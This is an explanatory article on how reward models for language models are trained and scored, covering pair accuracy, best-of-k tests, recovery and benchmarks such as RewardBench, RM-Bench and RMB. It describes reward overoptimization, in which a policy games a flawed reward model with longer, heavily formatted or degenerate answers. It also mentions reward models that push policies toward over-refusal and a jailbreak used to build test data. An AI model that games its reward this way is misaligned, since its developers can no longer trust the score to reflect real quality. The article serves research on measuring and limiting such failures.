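# How to score a reward model: accuracy on pairs, best-of-k, correlation, margin and calibration

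## What is a reward model, and what should its test score predict?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect the answer's quality. Developers of language models use one where no simple rule can grade the answer. A program can check the result of a sum, for example, but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Developers use the number to choose which of several answers a user sees, or to train a language model to give high-scoring answers more often. Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a language model then learns from the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls reward models proxy objectives because they stand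 in for preferences that nobody knows how to write down. They also stand in for the people who would otherwise judge the answers. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that open-source developers usually cannot afford to collect human feedback during training.

The language model whose answers the reward model scores goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

### Training on pairs

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The developer adds a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person (or, often, another language model) has marked as the better. Such a label carries no grade, so training needs a rule that connects two numbers with one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952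 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and their difference is the margin. The logistic function on the right turns any margain into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(better answer preferred). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

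Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a prompt asking why the sea has tides, giving answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The margin is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. If A's reward were 4, the margin would be 3 and the chance 95%. If A is labeled as the better answer, the loss on this pair is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the model had instead scored B higher by 1, the loss would be 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order, and hardly at all on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

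Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the margin at 1 and the probability at 73%. No training pair mixes answers to different prompts, so adding 100 to every reward on the tides prompt and subtracting 50 from every reward on another would not change the loss. Training on pairs fixes only differences within a prompt, so a reward of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another do not, by themselves, show which answer is better. For the same reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each of their reward models so that the starting policy's average reward was zero before they compared them. Doubling every reward, however, raises the margin from 1 to 2 and the probability from 73% to 88%, though the order of the answers stays the same.

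It is debatable how much of this a user of the reward model needs. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that only the order of the rewards matters for later optimisation, so the Bradley–Terry model is one option among several and an ordinary binary classifier can replace it. Whether order is enough depends a good deal on how the developer uses the rewards.

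The standard reward model is a scalar model trained on pairs, but there are other kinds. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a verdict, often after some reasoning, and a process reward model scores each step of a solution. The same questions about testing arise for these models.

### What people do with the number

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The order of the other answers makes no difference. Lambert connects the technique with the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of the answers that come out. The distance from the starting policy is usually measured by the KL divergence, which Gao and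 colleagues compute for best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 for 16 answers and about 10 for 60,000, so best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy even when n is very large. A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the answers that the reward model selected, which is known as rejection sampling.

Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. In each round the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with better than expected rewards become more probable and the others less so. The best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an extra model to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes the average over a group of answers to the same prompt instead. Either way, a constant added to every reward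 on a prompt largely cancels out, so the freedom that training on pairs leaves does little harm. The relative sizes of the gaps do enter the update. Most RLHF set-ups also subtract a penalty, and the policy then maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where λ sets how dearly the policy pays for moving away from a model that already writes well. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, partly because the rewards in that kind of training are harder to exploit.

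Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, which the reward model labels beforehand. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward. This term measures how much more probable answer y is under the policy than under the starting policy, scaled by a constant β. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 8,000 prompts and drew 16 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each reward model then scored all 128,000 answers. For every prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one, and the team trained the Llama model on the resulting pairs. The pairs don't record score margins, so training treats an answer that came first narrowly the same as one that came first by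 a wide margin.

### Gold reward, overoptimization and on-policy answers

All of these methods raise the reward model's score, but the developer wants good answers. To measure how far the score departs from answer quality, an experimenter needs a standard to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. It can be human judgement, a correctness check such as running the tests for a piece of code, or a stronger reward model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Because the large model could score any answer, they could track the gold reward throughout optimisation, which would have been far too expensive with people. The results apply to people only if the errors small reward models make in predicting the large model's scores resemble the errors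 reward models make in predicting human judgements, which is plausible but cannot be shown by this experiment.

Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Random noise in the score explains part of the effect. Suppose the score equals the gold reward plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers picked for a score 2 points above average will then have gold rewards only 1 point above average, on average, because noise accounts for the other point. Selecting for higher scores widens this gap. Under these assumptions, though, the gold reward would keep rising slowly, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. There must therefore be another kind of error as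 well, such as the reward model consistently overrating a type of answer that the policy learns to produce. According to Lambert, badly overoptimized policies can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters.

It therefore matters who wrote the answers in a test. Answers are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models. During policy-gradient training, the reward model scores only on-policy answers, and the policy changes with every update. A fixed test uses answers collected beforehand, mostly from other models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that accuracy on such answers may mislead when they differ much from the policy's own. The worry is reasonable, but using on-policy answers does not always make a test more predictive. Wen, Lou and colleagues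 (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built tests from answers by the model they later optimised, and these tests did not consistently predict the outcome better than a standard benchmark did.

### Why a cheap test, and what it should predict

The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and examine the policy. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of generative reward models, compares four GRPO runs of 100 steps each, with the same prompts, starting policy and settings, so that only the reward model differs. Each additional reward model requires another run. Frick and colleagues call the procedure prohibitively expensive. They used it on nine reward models, and then needed 12,190 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, to rank the resulting policies. Wen and colleagues also point out that if a policy turns out badly, the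 result does not show whether the reward model or the training run was at fault.

Scoring a stored set of answers takes very little compute in comparison. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary reward model needs only one pass through the network per answer, whereas a policy has to write its answers token by token. Generative reward models lose part of this advantage because they also write text. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that a good benchmark should predict performance in use and save researchers from running the full experiment.

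A test of reward models should rank them in the same order as the policies they produce. It doesn't need to predict how good each policy will be. If three reward models score 70%, 75% and 80%, the third should yield the best policy and the first the worst, but the gaps between the policies can be any size. Researchers usually report the agreement between the two rankings as a correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed.

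A test can rank two reward models in the wrong order, as one did in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored the correct answer above an incorrect one in 63% of test pairs, and the smaller InternLM2-7B-Reward did so in 60%. But voters rated the policy trained with the smaller model higher, at 1204 points against 1173, a gap well outside the margin of error.

The ranking of policies can depend on when in training they are compared. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained reward model peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model had a lower peak but stood at 542 at that step. The starting policy matters too. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that works well for one policy can be a poor guide for another. So evidence that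 a metric predicts the outcome of training applies to a particular starting policy, method and stopping point, and may not transfer to other combinations.

Tests of reward models use five main formats. Pair accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Best-of-k accuracy is how often it ranks the right answer first among k candidates. Correlation compares its rewards, or the ranking they imply, with graded scores from people or a stronger judge. Margin metrics use the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so they measure the size of the gap as well as which answer scores higher. Calibration is how closely the predicted probability that one answer is preferred matches how often it actually is. For example, among pairs with a margin of 1, the higher-scored answer should be preferred about 73% of the time.

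## What does accuracy on pairs measure, and what does it miss?

Pair accuracy is the usual headline score for a reward model. If each item in the test is a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, then

pair accuracy = (number of items with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / (number of items)

Random scores give an accuracy of about 50%. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two rewards are. In the tides example, rewards of 2 for the better answer and 1 for the worse count as one correct item, and so do rewards of 2 and 1.99. Equal rewards count as an error under this formula, though some authors award half a point for a tie. How ties are counted hardly matters for scalar reward models, which almost never give two answers the same score, but it can matter for a judge that grades from 1 to 10.

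### Why it became the standard

The training data already come in pairs, so a developer can set some aside as a test without collecting more. Some projects also ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer or have them rank four or more answers, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench*.

Pair accuracy is also unaffected by any rescaling that keeps the order of the answers, which matters because reward models put their scores on very different scales. Squared error, the average squared difference between reward and gold reward, changes when the rewards double, even though best-of-n sampling would still pick the same answers. For this reason, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer an error measure based on pairs. They also point out that if people only ever compare answers, it is unclear whether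 a true numerical reward exists beyond the order that the comparisons imply.

Accuracy on pairs can be measured for almost any kind of scorer. A language model acting as a judge only has to name the better answer. For a policy trained with DPO, the score is the term that replaces the reward in its training loss. The reward implied by the policy's probabilities also includes a part that is hard to compute, but that part depends only on the prompt and cancels out within a pair. Lambert and colleagues could therefore rank more than 80 models of several kinds on one leaderboard.

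### RewardBench and RM-Bench

Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested reward models on pairs left over from earlier RLHF projects. Annotators disagreed so often about those pairs that accuracy could not rise much above 60 to 70%. Wrong labels also narrow the differences between models' scores. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a reward model that orders every pair correctly will score 70%, and one that orders 80% of them correctly will score 62%.

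Lambert and colleagues therefore collected pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Their benchmark, RewardBench, has 2,985 of these pairs in four sections. The 358 Chat pairs mostly set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, for example GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a small early open model. Chat Hard (456 pairs) includes well-written answers to a slightly different instruction. In the Safety section (740 pairs), the better answer is a refusal if the prompt is dangerous and a helpful reply if it only sounds dangerous. The Reasoning section (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against buggy code, and reference solutions to maths problems against a model's wrong solutions. The overall score in 2024 was an average over these sections, with the older preference sets added at half weight. The best open model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B,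 scored 89.0% overall and 76.8% on Chat Hard, where some other models did worse than chance.

A strong model's answer differs from a weak model's in more than quality, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *RM-Bench*. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that RewardBench favours reward models trained on preferences that GPT-4 generated.

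GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers in RM-Bench, both good and bad, but the harmful ones came from an uncensored Llama model. For the chat section, the team used a jailbreaking technique to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and annotators confirmed the errors. One such error changed "superposition" to "entanglement" in "Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition". For code and maths, the team sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one correct and one incorrect answer.

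GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts. RM-Bench calls a comparison easy if the better answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Each prompt has three comparisons of each kind. A reward model that rewarded only elaborate style would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones and 50% on average.

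The best model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy, with 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard maths comparisons its accuracy was 28.4%, so it usually scored a wrong solution above a correct one when the wrong one was longer or better formatted.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared accuracy on their benchmark, RM-Bench, with the performance of four policies, each trained by PPO with a different reward model. Accuracy on RM-Bench correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The result is encouraging, but with only four reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

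Top scores on both tests are now close to the maximum. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.8% on RewardBench and 96.0% on RM-Bench, including 93.5% on the hard comparisons, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a very large set of curated pairs. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% on RM-Bench for a judge built on a newer language model, Qwen3.5-27B. However, models trained on ordinary data still do poorly on the hard comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on an unmodified public preference set scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons and 42.4% on the hard ones. Researchers still use both benchmarks, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) did in November.

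Pair accuracy is measured on a particular set of pairs, and a high score on one set may not carry over to another. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 94.3% on RewardBench and 42.1% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% on RewardBench were not consistently better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80%.

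### What the score leaves out

Pair accuracy ignores the size of the margin. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to the correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the version with the wrong word. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.01 gives the correct sentence only about a 50% chance of being preferred, yet the pair counts as a full success. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66, which counts as a full error. If the correct answer had received 4.65 instead of 4.48, neither result would have changed. Best-of-n sampling needs only the order, but policy-gradient training also uses the gaps, and Razin and colleagues prove that such training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

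Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure how much gold reward an error loses. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a study of how AI agents choose between candidate programs, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example with two programs. One scores 0.6 every time it runs. The other scores 0.61 with probability 51% and 0 otherwise. The second program wins 51% of comparisons, so ranking it first gives the highest accuracy, even though its average score is only 0.31.

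Sriraman and Block prove that if a reward model makes few errors on pairs drawn from the starting policy, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n achieves close to the best available win rate (the share of comparisons that its answers win). But few errors on pairs do not guarantee a small loss in average gold reward. This matters more in a medical application, where one terrible answer can outweigh many slightly better ones, than in a chat product that competes for users' votes, where win rate may be the main concern.

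Two reward models can also have the same accuracy and fail on different pairs. In the 2024 results for RM-Bench, BTRM-Qwen2-7B averaged 64.9% and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct 64.8%, but BTRM scored 90.7% on easy comparisons and 34.5% on hard ones, while SOLAR scored 57.5% and 69.4%. A policy trained with BTRM could raise its reward by writing longer answers with more formatting. With SOLAR, the same change would, if anything, tend to lower the reward. RewardBench's Safety section contains similar contrasts. UltraRM-13b ranked the refusal first on only 18% of the dangerous prompts but ranked the helpful reply first on 95% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 93% and 42%. Training with UltraRM would push a policy towards complying with everything, while training with Qwen would push it towards refusing too much.

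It also matters whether the errors fall among the best answers or the worst. Suppose a policy can give 100 different answers to a prompt, all equally likely, which makes 4,950 pairs. Reward model P ranks the worst answer first and the other 99 in the right order, so it gets 99 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98.0%. Reward model Q reverses the order of the 15 worst answers and ranks everything else correctly, so it gets 105 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 97.9%.

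In best-of-16 sampling, Q's errors practically never matter, because they could affect the choice only if all 16 draws came from the bottom 15 answers. The worst answer turns up among the 16 draws about 15% of the time, and P selects it whenever it does. With 500 draws, P selects the worst answer 99% of the time. So P is far more dangerous to use despite its slightly higher accuracy, and the danger increases with the number of draws. The example is extreme, but Wen and colleagues found that the ranks of the answers in a test affect how well accuracy predicts the outcome.

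### When errors are pure random noise

There is one case in which none of these omissions matters for best-of-n sampling. Wen and colleagues analysed it to see how accuracy should relate to overoptimization. Their model is

r = g + z

where r is the reward, g the gold reward and z random noise. Over the policy's answers to a prompt, g and z are normally distributed and independent of each other, with standard deviations σ_g and σ_z. The correlation between reward and gold reward is then

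ρ = σ_g / √(σ_g² + σ_z²)

which is 1 without noise and approaches 0 as the noise grows.

To get from ρ to accuracy, draw two answers at random and take the gap between their gold rewards and the gap between their rewards. Both gaps are normal with mean zero, and the correlation between them is again ρ. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the two gaps have the same sign. One can picture the gaps as the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where the lines meet at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The shadows have opposite signs for a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the accuracy a:

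a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues wrote the accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but this exact formula gives the same relationship. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) uses the formula to calculate how often a noisy human comparison of two items agrees with their true order.

The benefit of best-of-n sampling also follows from ρ. Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.42 for n = 8 and 1.77 for n = 16. Someone who could see the gold rewards would pick an answer that is, on average, m × σ_g better than a random one. The reward model's pick has a reward m standard deviations above average, but part of that is lucky noise, so its gold reward is only ρ × m × σ_g above average. The ratio of the two gains is the recovery, the share of the possible gain that the reward model achieves. It equals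 ρ for every n. Turning the accuracy formula around gives

recovery = ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2))

| Pair accuracy | Recovery (ρ) | Gold reward gained per point of reward (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 31% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 59% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 81% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

The last column shows what Wen and colleagues call the degree of overoptimization. The name is slightly confusing because a higher value means that less of the reward is illusory. In the earlier example, where gold reward and noise had equal variance, accuracy is 75% and recovery is 71%.

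Raising accuracy increases recovery most when accuracy is low. Going from 60% to 70% adds 28 percentage points of recovery, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 5. Drawing more answers is a poor substitute for a better reward model. In a calculation by Lee and colleagues under the same kind of assumptions, a judge with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to match a judge with 79.4% accuracy choosing from 8. The weaker judge recovers about 35% and the stronger one about 80%, so the weaker judge needs an m more than twice as large, and m grows very slowly with n.

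In this formula, a is the accuracy on random pairs of the policy's own answers, with correct labels, so a benchmark score can't simply be used in its place. Pairs that are further apart in quality are easier. A reward model with 70% accuracy on random pairs would score 94% on pairs whose gold rewards differ by three standard deviations (3σ_g) and 60% on pairs that differ by half a standard deviation. Its recovery is 59% whichever pairs it is tested on. A score of 97.8% on RewardBench, where many pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, therefore does not imply a recovery of 99.8%.

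When a reward model's only errors are random noise, its accuracy on random pairs determines how good its best-of-n picks will be relative to perfect ones, and the more accurate of two reward models is always the better choice. Real reward models also make systematic errors, and the formula can then be far off. For reward model P, which has an accuracy of 98%, the formula predicts a recovery of 99.8%, but with 500 draws P almost always returns the worst answer the policy can give.

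## What does picking the best of several candidates test that pairs do not?

A test with several candidates per prompt can expose failures like reward model P's, because the reward model gets credit only for the answer it ranks first, which is also the only answer that best-of-n sampling keeps.

### Accuracy, curves and recovery

Several scores belong to this family, and authors sometimes use "best-of-n" for all of them.

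Best-of-k accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer gets the highest reward. It needs one right answer and k − 1 wrong ones for each prompt. Malik and colleagues, for example, use one right and three wrong answers in most of RewardBench 2.

A best-of-k curve requires a gold score for every answer. For each k, the experimenter draws k answers to a prompt, has the reward model pick one and records the gold score of that answer. The curve plots the average of these scores against k. Frick and colleagues take 32 answers per prompt from the same model and give each a gold score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A second curve shows the average score if the best of the k answers were always picked. If a policy solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, perfect picks are correct 59% of the time at k = 4 and 97% at k = 16.

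Frick and colleagues reduce the curve to a few numbers. The end score is its value at k = 32, and the maximum achieved performance is its highest value at any k. The two differ only if the curve peaks earlier and then falls. In that case, the maximum overstates the performance a user can expect, since a user without gold scores can't tell where the peak is. They also report the squared difference between the gold score of the pick and that of the best answer present, averaged over all k. With gold scores of 0 and 1, this is how often the reward model picks a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

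Recovery compares the pick with both a random choice and a perfect one:

recovery = (average gold score of picks − average gold score of random answers) / (average gold score of best answers − average gold score of random answers)

Recovery is 100% for perfect picks, 0% for random picks and negative for picks that are worse than random. If each prompt has one right answer and the wrong ones are all equally bad, recovery equals (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where accuracy is best-of-k accuracy. With four candidates, an accuracy of 70% is then a recovery of 60%.

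With graded answers, accuracy and recovery can differ a lot. If the gold scores are 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.20, a reward model that picks the 0.89 answer fails the item but recovers 97% of the possible gain. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5 as the judge and four answers per prompt. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random choice, and its recovery was 21.0%. The rescaling formula would give only 9%, so the judge's wrong picks must have been better than average, or it must have been right more often where the choice mattered most.

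### A worked example

Suppose four answers to one prompt have gold scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Reward model S ranks them correctly except that it swaps the 0.5 and 0.4 answers. Reward model T swaps the 0.9 and 0.5 answers instead. Four answers make six pairs, and each model gets one wrong, so both have a pair accuracy of 83%.

S picks the 0.9 answer and T picks the 0.5 answer. A random choice would score 0.525 on average, so the possible gain is 0.9 − 0.525 = 0.375. S achieves all of that gain, for a recovery of 100%. T scores 0.025 below random choice, for a recovery of about −7%.

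The whole best-of-k curve follows from the same four answers, by averaging over every set of k that they contain:

| k | Perfect picks | Picks by S | Picks by T | Recovery of S | Recovery of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 89% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.600 | 91% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 100% | −7% |

T's curve peaks at 0.617 when k = 2 and then falls to 0.500 at k = 4, which is overoptimization on a very small scale. In a pair, the answer T scores highest is often compared with the 0.4 or 0.3 answer, both of which are worse, but among all four it is always chosen over the 0.9 answer. Random noise can also lower recovery as k grows if the gold scores are not normally distributed. But if the noise affects every answer equally, the picks are on average no worse than random. A negative recovery across many prompts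 therefore suggests that the reward model scores a particular kind of answer too highly.

Pair accuracy can't distinguish S from T because it gives every pair the same weight. Among k answers, only k − 1 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs include the best one. That share is 2/k, which is half of the pairs for four answers and 6% for 32. But best-of-4 accuracy slightly overrates S, because S would have picked the 0.4 answer over the 0.5 one if the policy had not produced the 0.9 answer.

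### Why more candidates make the test harder

Many pair tests, including RewardBench, already compare a right answer with a wrong one. If each item instead has k candidates, only one of them right, the right answer has to outscore k − 1 wrong answers instead of one, and random scores succeed with probability 1/k instead of 1/2.

At k = 4, a reward model passes an item only if it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones. A scalar reward model's errors in these comparisons are not independent, because the right answer's score enters all three. If that score is too low, the right answer may lose several of them at once. With random scores, the model passes 25% of items, whereas independent errors would give 0.5³ = 12.5%. With a pair accuracy of 90%, independent errors would give 0.9³ = 73%, but the figure is 78% if all wrong answers are equally bad and every score has normal noise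 of the same size. Whatever form the errors take, a pair accuracy of 90% puts best-of-4 accuracy between 70%, if no item contains more than one error, and 90%, if errors always come three at a time.

Where it falls in that range depends on what causes the errors. Suppose a reward model misinterprets 10% of prompts, scores every wrong answer to them above the right one, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its pair accuracy is 90%, and so is its best-of-k accuracy for any k. Suppose another reward model scores one wrong answer in ten above the right one on every prompt, perhaps because those answers sound confident. Its pair accuracy is also 90%, but its best-of-k accuracy is 73% with three wrong answers and 4% with 31. In best-of-n sampling, the first model's errors would affect at most 10% of prompts, whereas the second model's would spoil the choice on almost every prompt once n was large.

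The right answer passes only if it outscores every wrong answer. Adding wrong answers makes it more likely that one has a feature the reward model overrates, and optimisation also tends to find such answers. A small k still misses rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 has a fault that the reward model rewards heavily, about 0.3% of items with three wrong answers will include one, compared with 63% of samples of 1,000. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) also recommends several comparisons per prompt, and RewardMATH, a mathematics benchmark from *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, compares one correct solution with many wrong ones.

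### How much optimisation a given k represents

The KL divergence gives a rough idea of how far a best-of-k test reaches. Rank everything the policy might write to a prompt by reward, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to have any u. For the best of n answers, the probability density of u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, so answers near the top become almost n times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the picks. The average of log u over the picks is −1/n, so the result is

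KL divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The pick's win rate against a fresh answer, as scored by the reward model itself, also depends only on n. The n candidates and the fresh answer are each equally likely to have the highest reward, so the pick wins with probability n/(n + 1).

| n | KL divergence (upper bound) | Win rate by the reward model's own scores (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
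| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound. Earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a policy with two possible answers, each with probability one half. For any n, selection can at most return the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 2.50 at n = 32. The gap is small when the policy rarely writes the same answer twice in n attempts, as with long answers, but can be large for multiple-choice questions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound and extends the approach to other measures of distance between policies.

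Frick and colleagues chose 32 answers per prompt to get more varied answers and a harder test of robustness to overoptimization. They also note that the resulting KL divergence is close to what PPO training produces. However, two policies with the same KL divergence from the starting policy can write very different answers. PPO can make a policy frequently write an answer that the starting policy would write once in a million attempts, and best-of-32 sampling would almost never produce that answer.

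### RMB: pairs and lists from the same answers

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses both formats with the same prompts and answers, so it allows a fairly direct comparison. Its 2,134 requests for help and 1,021 prompts that try to elicit harmful content come mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Fourteen language models wrote the answers. GPT-4 Turbo then listed up to five features that a good answer to each prompt should have and graded every answer from 1 to 5 according to how many it had.

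Two answers with different grades can form a pair if the gap is less than 2.5 points. Each best-of-n list contains a winner and two to five answers with lower grades. A prompt can have several winners, so a winner is the best answer in its list but not always the best answer to the prompt. The helpfulness part has 10,067 pairs and 2,109 lists, and the harmlessness part has 7,064 pairs and 1,677 lists.

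A scalar reward model passes a list if it gives the winner the highest score. A language model acting as a judge compares the winner with each of the other answers separately and has to prefer the winner every time. The results for six of the 19 models were as follows:

| Model | Type | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
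| GPT-4o | judge | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | judge | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | scalar | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | scalar | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | judge | 61.3% | 28.9% | 60.2% | 24.9% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | scalar | 56.2% | 35.5% | 54.5% | 35.1% |

Scores on lists were 17.5 percentage points lower on average than on pairs. The fall was larger for judges (19.1 points on helpfulness and 22.2 on harmlessness) than for scalar reward models (16.7 and 15.8). Zhou and colleagues point out that judges sometimes stay neutral on harmful material because of their own safety rules. The scoring method for lists probably also contributes. A judge makes each comparison afresh, so its errors are more independent than those of a reward model, which gives each answer one fixed score. In a list with two losers,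 a judge that guesses at random prefers the winner to both losers a quarter of the time, while a reward model that assigns random scores does so a third of the time. This would explain why Llama-2-70B-chat scores higher than the Tulu model on pairs but lower on lists. Newer judges do better but still drop on lists. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports 84.8% on RMB's pairs and 74.2% on its lists for Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge with 7 billion parameters.

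Zhou and colleagues also argue that lists separate models better because the scores spread more widely. On helpfulness, the standard deviation across models was 12.1 points for lists and 7.6 for pairs. But the wider spread alone does not make lists the more precise test, because the random error may grow just as much. If the items were independent, the standard error of a typical score would be about 1.1 points on the 2,109 lists and 0.4 points on the 10,067 pairs, so the spread would be about 11 times the error for lists and 18 times for pairs. Many pairs share a prompt, so the real error on pairs is larger than this estimate.

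Pairs and lists rank the models in much the same order. Zhou and colleagues report a rank correlation between the two formats of 0.93 on helpfulness and 0.65 on harmlessness. The lower figure seems to come mostly from a mistake in the results table, though they treat it as a real difference between the two goals. Two Skywork judges have the same harmlessness score for pairs as for lists, 61.4% for one judge and 57.8% for the other, although both score above 78% on pairs in every harmlessness category. Without these two models, the harmlessness correlation is 0.91. The paper's remark that such critic models do better on lists than on pairs is based on the same two entries, so it should be disregarded.

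To find out which format predicts results in use, Zhou and colleagues had scalar reward models pick the best of five answers, which came from one language model in some runs and from five different models in others. They evaluated the picks on MixEval and its harder version, which have questions with known answers, on Arena-Hard, a test of helpfulness, and on AdvBench, a safety test. They then ranked the reward models by the quality of their picks and correlated that ranking with the one from each reward-model benchmark. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, and its lists generally correlated more strongly than its pairs. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly.

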